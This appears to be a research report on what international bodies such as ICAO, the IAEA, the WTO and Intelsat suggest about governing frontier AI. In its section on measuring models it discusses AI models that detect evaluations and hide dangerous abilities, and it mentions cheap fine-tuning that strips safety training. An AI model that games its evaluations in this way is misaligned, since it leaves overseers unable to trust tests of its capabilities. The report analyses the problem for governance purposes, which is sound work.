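Comparing ICAO's different tasks helps because the organisation and most of its members stay the same.

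| Task | Shared interest | Visible harm | Market access at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of airlines flying to the US or EU | Strong | Yes | Yes | Large gains, many causes |
| Safety of airlines flying only within poor countries | Fairly strong | Partly | Very little | Slower or uneven progress |
| Limiting emissions | Weak | Mostly no | The EU tried and retreated | Little effect so far |
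| Preventing attacks by states | Absent for the attacker | Yes | Sometimes, through other states | Mainly condemnation |

A shared interest in safety is the best-supported explanation of why ICAO's members could agree. The Chicago and CORSIA negotiations both fit this explanation, because governments found agreement much harder when they expected to lose from one another's gains. These cases differ in other ways too, so the evidence supports only moderate confidence that the shared interest made agreement possible.

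Visible accidents helped make flying safer because investigators could find faults and engineers could fix them. Visibility explains ICAO's own success less convincingly, since national investigators would have studied many of the same crashes without ICAO. Accidents and smaller incidents are also only partly visible. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018–2023 had a published final report. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece who feared blame and damage to their careers if they reported smaller incidents. The loss of MH17 was highly visible, but this did not make Russia cooperate.

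The threat of losing market access probably did cause some governments to improve their supervision. Thailand's reforms followed a specific warning and a threat to its airlines' revenue. The evidence that this pressure reduced deaths is weaker, because it also depends on whether better supervision prevents crashes. Exclusion also seems to require some agreement on the rule it enforces, as the EU found in 2012.

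## What statistics on many treaties and organisations show

The IAEA and ICAO are easy to study because both have lasted for more than 65 years, publish a lot of data and have attracted many researchers, but these same traits make them atypical. Few people have heard of the International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, and nobody has proposed it as a model for an AI institution. It opened in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had nine members when the First World War broke out, then lost funding and soon stopped work.

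People who study only organisations that survived can't tell which features helped them survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, gives the example of NATO. Many scholars have tried to explain why it outlived the Cold War, but few have compared it with the alliances that dissolved. Data on hundreds of organisations and treaties reduce this bias and help estimate how often new bodies fail. But the measurements are cruder, and most of the cases resemble an AI agency much less than the IAEA does.

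### How long organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. But 61 of those had successors that took over at least some of their work, as the UN did from the League of Nations, and 40 merged with or were absorbed by other organisations. The other 117, or 21% of the original 561, ended outright.

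Young organisations are the most vulnerable. Of the 561 organisations, 47 (8%) died within ten years, and about half of all deaths came within 20 years. Global organisations died less often than regional ones (28% against 41%). At any given age, technical and scientific organisations were about 40% less likely to die than economic ones. Security organisations were about 80% more likely than economic ones to end without a merger or successor. An AI inspectorate would do technical work on a security problem, so it is unclear which figure applies.

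Organisations with more members lasted longer. But successful organisations attract members, so founders can't assume that a large membership would make a new one last longer.

### Organisations that meet but do little

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, year by year. An organisation was "alive" in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted. It was a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and "dead" if it was inactive. About 52% of the sample was alive, 38% zombie and 10% dead.

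These figures are useful but rough. The model predicts trade from things like the size of the economies and the distance between them. Because it is fitted to average trade, some groups of countries will trade more than predicted and others less, even if no organisation has any effect. Some of the 52% may therefore be classed as alive only by chance. Some of the organisations classed as zombies may also be useful. Gray describes how the Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after its founding in 1975, but later built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

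Gray finds that organisations do better when their secretariats can make decisions without constant approval from members, and when they are in cities where people want to live. Gray measures how unattractive a city is by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for working there. For example, the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively well off. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. Gray controls for members' wealth and conflicts, but a city's hardship pay may still partly reflect other regional problems that would weaken any organisation.

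### Pooling 224 studies of treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of treaty effects across all policy areas in the journal PNAS, under the title *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* describe what the team did:

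1. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries.
2. About 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine.
3. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). This put outcomes as different as child labour and trade on one scale.
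4. They averaged the results for each policy area and compared treaties with different designs.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice linked to better results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement.

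This is bad news for an AI body that could only watch and report. The team planned the comparisons by policy area and enforcement in advance, according to its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it probably did not just select striking results. But there are several reasons to be less pessimistic than the review's title.

A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a higher Z doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. An improvement of 5 percentage points has a Z of 1 if the standard error is 5 points, and a Z of 2.5 if it is 2 points. Trade researchers have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas human rights researchers often have to turn written reports on fewer than 200 governments into scores. Trade treaties may therefore look more effective than human rights treaties partly because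 researchers have better data on trade.

Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. If the true Z is 1, a single study will reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 only about 17% of the time. Such weak studies are common, and Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues found that most methodologists greatly overestimate the statistical power of political science research (its ability to detect real effects). Pooling studies helps if they measure similar things, but these studies cover very different treaties. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", although their title includes only the first possibility.

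The finding on enforcement has a selection problem. Governments accept penalties more readily for rules they already intend to keep, so treaties with penalties might do better even if nobody used the penalties. The same problem affects the finding that treaties had larger effects when measured at signing than at later stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty may itself change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have just decided to change anyway.

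The review also linked smaller negotiating forums to larger effects. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so subject matter could explain much of this difference.

The 53 treaties are not a random sample either, because more than 250,000 treaties exist and researchers tend to study the prominent ones. Many treaties also have no organisation with its own staff to support them, so the average effect of treaties is only indirect evidence about the effect of an agency.

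### Treaties that seem to do harm

The worst results in the review were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. In that case, the treaty could deflect criticism from the governments it was meant to restrain, and an AI agreement without penalties might do the same.

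But this harm is hard to establish. Nearly every country joined the convention within a few years, so there are few non-members to compare members with. Monitors may also have become stricter. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that groups such as Amnesty International judge governments by higher standards than they used to, which can make an improving country look as if it is not improving.

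Results also depend on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which found weak evidence that ratification increased measles vaccination but no significant effect on uptake of another childhood vaccine. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) argues that newer studies may have credited human rights treaties with improvements that were part of a long-term trend.

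A more recent assessment of environmental treaties is consistent with the review. After talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater wrote in *Nature* that most environmental treaties have not been effective and called the pattern "institutional paralysis", according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. This adds only a little evidence because it is an expert judgement rather than a new statistical test.

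### What a high compliance rate proves

These results seem to conflict with an older observation that countries keep most of their treaty promises. In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally try to comply, and that violations mostly come from vague wording, a lack of money or skills, and the time it takes to make changes. On this view, a treaty body should help countries comply, and harsh penalties are mostly a distraction.

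George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is high because most treaties require countries to change little. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper an agreement is, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to prevent it. Shallow agreements need little enforcement, so a record consisting mostly of them can't show that enforcement is unnecessary for deep ones.

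Every member of the Helsinki Protocol, a 1985 agreement on acid rain, complied with it, but this is compatible with the protocol having had a large effect or almost none. Members promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993, and together they cut them by more than half. But Britain refused to join and still cut its emissions by roughly a third. Helm and Sprinz's *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* lists other reasons why emissions might have fallen, including better technology, greater environmental awareness and the collapse of Eastern European economies.

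Simmons tried to measure the effect of a treaty commitment in a study published in 2000. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its rules, a promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that the countries that accepted it were the ones already in a position to keep the promise. Von Stein used a statistical model to correct for unobserved differences between countries that had accepted and those that had not, and found that the commitment itself had little effect.

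Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both select cooperative countries and change what they do. They argued that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the unobserved differences, and that selection explained little of the gap between the two results. They are right that evidence of selection does not prove the effect is zero, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about compliance rates still holds. For an AI agreement, it would help to record the plans each developer had before negotiations started.

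### One organisation, opposite results

An institution's effect on trade should be easy to estimate. Countries have recorded trade in money for decades, and more than 150 have joined the WTO or the agreement it replaced in 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Yet in 2004 the economist Andrew Rose compared the trade of members and non-members and found little sign that membership increased it.

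In 2007 Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz found that the GATT substantially increased trade. Their result differed from Rose's largely because they defined membership differently. Many colonies, newly independent countries and provisional members had GATT rights and duties without being formal members. Rose had counted them as outsiders, while Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz counted them as participants.

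Simple made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose that two participating countries trade 120 units a year and two real outsiders trade 100, so the true effect is 20%. If 80% of the pairs that a study calls outsiders are really participants, the average for that group is:

0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 116

The measured effect is then 120 ÷ 116 − 1, or about 3%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The organisation did the same thing in both cases, and only its membership changed.

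*Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates of how membership affects trade from 71 papers. The most extreme estimates imply that membership cut trade by more than 99% or increased it 3,000-fold, neither of which is believable. The average estimate was a 23% increase in trade between two members and a 14% increase between a member and a non-member. The estimate for two members rose to about 50% after the researchers accounted for differences in how the studies were done. An important difference was whether a study included trade within each country, which helps to show whether businesses started selling abroad instead of at home.

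Campos and colleagues found no evidence that journals had favoured positive results, perhaps because the debate began with a negative one. Their own estimates of how much the WTO increases trade, from nine databases, range from 38% to 54%, with larger effects for goods than for services. It is now fairly clear that the WTO increases trade, but the size of the increase is still uncertain.

### Scoring an institution against its potential

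Helm and Sprinz developed a score for comparing institutions with different aims. It is part of what researchers call the Oslo-Potsdam solution, and the formula is:

score = (actual − no-regime) ÷ (optimum − no-regime)

"Actual" is what countries did, "no-regime" is what they would have done without the institution, and "optimum" is what a perfect institution would have achieved. A score of 0 means the institution had no effect, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

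Suppose that countries cut a pollutant by 35%, that they would have cut it by 20% without a treaty, and that the best possible treaty would have led to a 60% cut. The score is (35 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or about 0.38. Changing only the assumed counterfactual gives:

| Cut without the treaty | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.17 |
| 35% | 0 |

If experts disagree by ten points about what would have happened anyway, the treaty could look twice as good or twice as bad. The score is especially unstable when the potential improvement is small. If the optimal cut were 25% and the cut without a treaty 20%, each extra point of actual cuts would add 0.2 to the score. Because the score measures how well an institution used its opportunity rather than how much good it did, such a treaty could score 0.8 by cutting the pollutant by an extra four points, while a treaty with more to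 do might score 0.25 by cutting it by an extra 20.

Helm and Sprinz asked experienced policy experts what would have happened without two European air pollution treaties and averaged their answers. They found that both treaties had helped but fallen well short of the optimum. If the experts shared blind spots, averaging would not remove the resulting error.

The political scientist Oran Young objected that using game theory to model the world without a treaty assumes that countries don't cooperate at all, which exaggerates what the treaty did. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal reply that game theory doesn't require people to be purely selfish, and that countries may find ways to cooperate without a treaty. They cite experiments in which people could keep money or put it into a common pot that benefited everyone. Players contributed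 40–60% of their money in single rounds, but contributions typically fell to 15–20% after five rounds. It would therefore be too pessimistic to forecast no cooperation, and too optimistic to expect cooperation to stay at its early level.

Young also pointed out that people disagree about the optimum and that the score leaves out side effects, so an institution could score well while doing more harm than good. People would disagree sharply about the optimum for an AI body, since some think it is a long pause and others think it is faster development.

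### The Montreal Protocol

Scientists may have modelled what would have happened without the 1987 Montreal Protocol better than they have for any other treaty. The protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Chemists understand the reactions well, and scientists can measure the gases in the air without relying on government reports. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

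In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year and two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The chemistry is solid, but the 3% is an assumption about how companies and governments would have behaved. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries would have chosen to make their early cuts even without the protocol. The United States, for instance, had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

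A simple calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that use of these chemicals in 2020 was 2% of its 1987 level, and that the optimum was zero:

| Yearly change without the protocol | Use in 2020 without it (1987 = 100) | Reduction due to the protocol | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 265 | 263 | 0.99 |
| 0% | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
| −3% | 37 | 35 | 0.95 |

The reduction varies more than sevenfold, but the score hardly changes because actual use is close to the optimum. If the protocol had made no difference by 2020, worldwide use would have fallen by about 11% a year for 33 years without it. That is very hard to believe, since demand in developing countries was growing. The evidence that the protocol worked is therefore strong, even though nobody knows exactly what would have happened without it.

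The protocol also had features that many environmental treaties lack. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. This fits the review's finding on enforcement, but the substitutes were also fairly cheap and few companies made CFCs, so the design was not the only reason the protocol succeeded. Every UN member eventually joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, so a statistical study that relied on comparing the two groups could miss one of the clearest successes of any treaty.

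### A rough base rate

The studies above allow a rough estimate of how likely a new organisation is to still exist after ten years, be active, and change countries' behaviour in the way its founders intended, although nobody has measured this directly.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data give an organisation a 92% chance of lasting ten years. Of the 90 organisations in Gray's data that were not dead, 52 (58%) were alive rather than zombies. Hoffman and colleagues report average effects, not the share of treaties that worked, so the chance that an active organisation changes behaviour has to be a guess. The guesses below follow the pattern they found.

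| Reference class | Lasts ten years | Active if it lasts | Changes behaviour if active | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA and ICAO only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trade and finance bodies | 92% | 58% | 75% | 40% |
| Other bodies, with enforcement | 92% | 58% | 50% | 27% |
| Other bodies, without enforcement | 92% | 58% | 20% | 11% |

The top row assumes, probably correctly, that both agencies changed behaviour at least somewhat. It shows how misleading a reference class of famous survivors can be. Among the other rows, the estimate varies by a factor of almost four depending on the reference class, and nearly all of that variation comes from the guesses in the fourth column. Survival matters much less, since using technical organisations instead of all organisations would raise the chance of lasting ten years only from 92% to about 95%.

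The definition of "active" matters more. Gray counts an organisation as active only if its members trade as much as expected. This partly overlaps with changing behaviour, so multiplying the two rates probably gives too low a figure. If holding meetings were enough, nearly every surviving organisation would qualify, and the bottom three rows would range from 18% to 69%. Those figures are probably too high, because an organisation that only holds meetings is less likely to change anything. For an AI body with real penalties, 20–50% seems a reasonable starting estimate before considering anything specific to AI, while 10–20% is more plausible for one without penalties.

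These figures cover only organisations that were founded, and many proposals never get that far. In 1948 governments agreed in Havana on a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it and the organisation never opened. Governments had meant GATT as a stopgap, but it governed world trade for the next 47 years.

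## How far lessons from older agencies carry over to AI

Using a base rate means treating an AI agency as an average member of some group of organisations. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" instead pick one organisation and expect the new one to turn out similarly. This works only if the features that produced the old result are also present in the new case, and other similarities don't count. Nuclear physicists and AI researchers both warned the public about their own work, but that is no evidence of whether inspectors in a data centre would catch cheating.

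### Outcomes, mechanisms and warnings

How much has to match depends on what someone wants to carry over.

Lessons about outcomes require the most similarity between AI and the older agency's field. The number of nuclear powers has stayed in single figures under the nuclear regime. This supports the claim that an AI regime could keep dangerous AI in a few hands only if AI has counterparts to everything that kept the number down, including inspections, American alliances and the high cost of a bomb.

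A mechanism, such as "inspection deters cheating", requires only something to inspect, a decent chance of finding violations, and someone willing to punish them. But it predicts only the direction of one influence, not the final result.

Warnings need the least evidence, because a single case can show that a failure is possible. The case of Iraq is enough to establish that inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a secret programme. Differences between AI and the older cases can even strengthen a warning. A copy of an AI model is much easier to hide than the laboratories in which the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, so unverified promises about models deserve even less trust.

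Suppose, for illustration, that each relevant feature of the old case has an independent 80% chance of being present for AI. An outcome that depended on five features then has a 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, chance of carrying over, and a mechanism that depended on three has a 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%, chance. These are the chances that the old case is a good reason to expect the same result for AI. The chance of the result itself may differ, since it could also come about in some other way.

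### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz mainly found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely similar. Critics usually object that the technologies are too different, but that objection has less force against these uses.

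Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. Others draw lessons from past failures. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers' ideas would leak even with wartime security. He argued that developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for it. Researchers also use the comparison to show that bold plans for AI aren't absurd, since Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

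Only the lessons from failures help much in predicting what a new body would do. Borrowed concepts help people ask better questions, and Bohr's example shows that serious people can propose international control, but his proposal failed. However, someone who took only warnings from nuclear history would be too pessimistic, because warnings describe what can go wrong without showing how often it does.

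The review can't show how useful the comparison with nuclear history is overall. Hatz included only works that engaged with that history and made recommendations for AI, which leaves out many people who think the comparison is pointless. Hatz also notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that much of this research rests on a single case. Researchers first studied the 1940s and have more recently turned to the IAEA and arms control treaties, and the most relevant parallel may change faster than they can study it.

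### Nuclear technology, aviation and AI side by side

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Civil aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, in kilograms | Yes, states register each aircraft | Chips yes, copies of a model no |
| Producers | 6–59 makers of each export-controlled item | Two companies make most large airliners | 1–3 firms at many steps of the chip supply chain; 5–10 leading developers; a huge number of people adapting open models |
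| Speed of change | Decades | Years to decades | Months |
| Visibility of failure | Explosions obvious, secret diversion hidden | Crashes obvious, smaller incidents often hidden | Some failures obvious, others hard to notice or trace |
| Agreement on the danger | Strong after 1945 | Strong | Growing but disputed |
| Military value | Very high | Modest for airliners | High, often from the same chips and models |
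| Ownership | Mostly states at first | Private and state | Mostly private |

Each lesson depends on only a few of these features, so counting resemblances is a poor way to choose among the older agencies. Accident investigation, for example, works when investigators can trace a failure to its cause and someone can then fix every aircraft of that type. This lesson carries over quite well to models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can fix a fault for all its users at once, which is easier than modifying thousands of aircraft. It carries over poorly to models that people have downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

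Nearly every lesson from older agencies is harder to apply to AI because AI may change faster than they make rules. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years. If a new generation of models appears every six months, a standard proposed today would arrive four generations later. The IAEA was slower still. Belfield notes that its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, which he counts as 13 years after its founding.

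### Software and the hardware behind it

The most common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that inspectors can't physically measure software. Afina and Lewis (2023) make this argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. A bomb requires special materials, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. AI is general-purpose software that people can copy, and open releases make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq, but they reject the idea that this success carries over to AI.

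Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of training, which he compares to uranium enrichment because both need a scarce input and large, visible facilities. On 2024 trends, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a top-end AI chip, so an agency could track those and ignore the ones in phones and laptops.

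AI chips are easier to control than uranium in that they become outdated within a few years, while hidden uranium stays useful for centuries. A country that loses its supply of chips is therefore soon at a disadvantage. But chips are harder to find, because they aren't radioactive and inspectors can't detect them by their traces. Belfield suggests sending each chip a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip far away. The agency could then check where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

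The evidence from the last two years supports both sides. Computing power remains very concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data that put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 at about three quarters and China's at about 15%. But by December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 0.05% of the ten million or more that Belfield's 2030 training run would need. One such network couldn't supply a run of that size, although others may have gone undetected.

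Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a much bigger problem for the comparison. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American chip restrictions, released a model that it claimed rivalled the leading closed ones. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included small versions with official instructions for running them locally. Researchers have shown that further training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, can undo a model's safety training, and an inspectorate that counts computation would not notice a change that small. The method also works on closed models if the company lets customers adjust them.

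A threshold for computation also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will matter as much in 2050 as today. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, far below the threshold in Belfield's plan. He expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few models. That would keep the agency's work manageable, but systems as capable as today's best would no longer be covered.

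An inspectorate could still act before the weights are released, because the companies that release strong open models also need data centres to train them. But it could do so only if those companies' countries were members. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones, yet Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Even if such an agency inspected its own members perfectly, models with similar capabilities might appear on the internet within a year.

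Slowing a technology's spread by controlling a scarce input still works for AI training in 2026, though its success depends mainly on China's membership. It doesn't work for controlling what people do with a model once they have it. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smugglers, foreign providers and private machines, all unmonitored. He still concludes that AI will probably need an international body with a role like the IAEA's, supported by chips that can attest to how people are using them. Many existing chips lack that feature, and replacing them would take years.

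### Agreement about the danger

Hiroshima convinced governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was distracting people from harms that were already happening. They suggest that without shared fear, there would be much less basis for an AI agency.

There is more agreement than this objection implies. Wasil and colleagues note that over 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from misuse and misalignment at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. On 6 July 2026 Guterres called for worldwide controls at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to allAfrica (2026), and by September 135 leaders were raising concerns about AI at the General Assembly. But that count would include both a leader who fears job losses and one who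 fears a rogue superintelligence. The United States, the most important government, also remains unconvinced, at least in public. In September Trump played down the risk just before Guterres warned about it, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

Both sides overrate agreement about the danger, which wasn't enough to secure a deal in the nuclear case. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, when hardly anyone doubted what a bomb could do. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both had an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

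There is little sign yet that Washington and Beijing would both gain by limiting who else gets the most capable AI models. Their planned channel for AI incidents suggests that they both want to avoid accidents, which is a weaker common interest. Chinese companies also give away strong models, which a government that wanted to limit the spread of AI would be unlikely to allow. This objection therefore remains fairly strong against a treaty with China and the United States as partners, but it is weaker against an agreement among allies.

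### Measuring what a model can do

A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is without the test changing the result. AI models are harder to test because, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem, according to Rost. After comparing six governance arrangements, Rost argues that disclosure works when a company is merely keeping secrets but becomes less effective when the system can game its own tests. Rost presents this as a hypothesis, since one person rated all six cases.

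The IAEA has had to deal with deception by governments, but never by the nuclear material it inspects. An AI model, however, might recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability. Repeating tests corrects random errors but not this kind of deception. Suppose a test catches a dangerous ability nine times out of ten. Three independent tests would all miss it only once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise tests of this kind and hide the ability. However many of these tests were run, they would miss at least half of the dangerous models.

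Belfield proposes measuring computation instead, as a stand-in for capability. He admits that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal it. Computation is a reasonable measure for deciding which training runs deserve attention, but an inspector can't use it to determine whether the resulting model is safe. Belfield also relies on evaluations for the evidence that would lead governments to agree about the risk, so both of his replies are weaker if models can fool the evaluations.

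Civilian AI is also hard to tell from military AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can see when a country is moving towards a bomb. AI has no such gap, and Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, Xinhua reported. A treaty that excludes military AI, as Trager and colleagues propose for their organisation, could therefore exempt the same chips and models that it regulates in civilian hands.

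Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to test products before selling them, and from the IPCC. The measurement problem remains under the FDA comparison because an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested. The FDA can also forbid sales within one country, and no international body has that power over AI. The IPCC comparison is safer because a panel that collects evidence doesn't have to certify that any particular model is harmless.

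### What Rafael Grossi said

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical about governing AI globally. In an interview published on 7 July 2026, the day after Guterres's appeal in Geneva, he said he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone pretend to govern it all together. He wanted a practical approach based on some common criteria, and to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published the interview under the headline *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), or "Grossi opposed global control of artificial intelligence".

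Grossi's remarks are milder than the headline. His common criteria and minimum guarantees are close to the common baselines that Guterres asked for. He did not say that inspections of chips or data centres would fail, and his point about complexity applies much more to algorithms than to hardware. His Rosatom example is less encouraging than he makes it sound, because Rosatom belongs to a state that has signed agreements with the IAEA. The leading AI developers are mostly private companies, which have no obligations to an international agency unless their governments impose them.

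Grossi's doubts deserve to be taken seriously because he knows inspections better than almost anyone, but he is not an expert on AI. He also had a reason to be careful, because he was running to succeed Guterres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, and the United States, which rejects global control of AI, can veto any candidate. The rival candidate who called for nuclear-style regulation of AI took the opposite position in September, warning that a third world war would involve AI too, as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported. Even the comparison with nuclear regulation is ambiguous, because nuclear power stations in most countries have international inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons outside the agency's safeguards.

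### Intelsat and the choice of comparison

The IAEA is a poor guide for a joint AI project because it has never built a reactor for the world to share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes the satellite consortium as a model instead, to complement others such as CERN and the Manhattan Project.

President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. In August 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to pursue it. Two years later, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

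Votes followed each country's expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute this share, but never below 50.5%. The rules for important decisions were cleverer than a simple majority:

1. A proposal needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European votes were necessary.
2. If 60 days passed without agreement, 8.5% was enough for some subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could then delay a decision but not block it for ever.

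The United States could stop anything but could not pass an important decision alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

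Not all of this impressive result was due to the international structure. The United States had the technology to go ahead alone, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. Forethought thinks the likely alternative was a monopoly owned by AT&T, the American telephone company, which would probably have offered an international service sooner but neglected poor countries. If so, Intelsat mainly affected who got the service, on what terms and with what kind of satellite, rather than whether satellites carried telephone calls.

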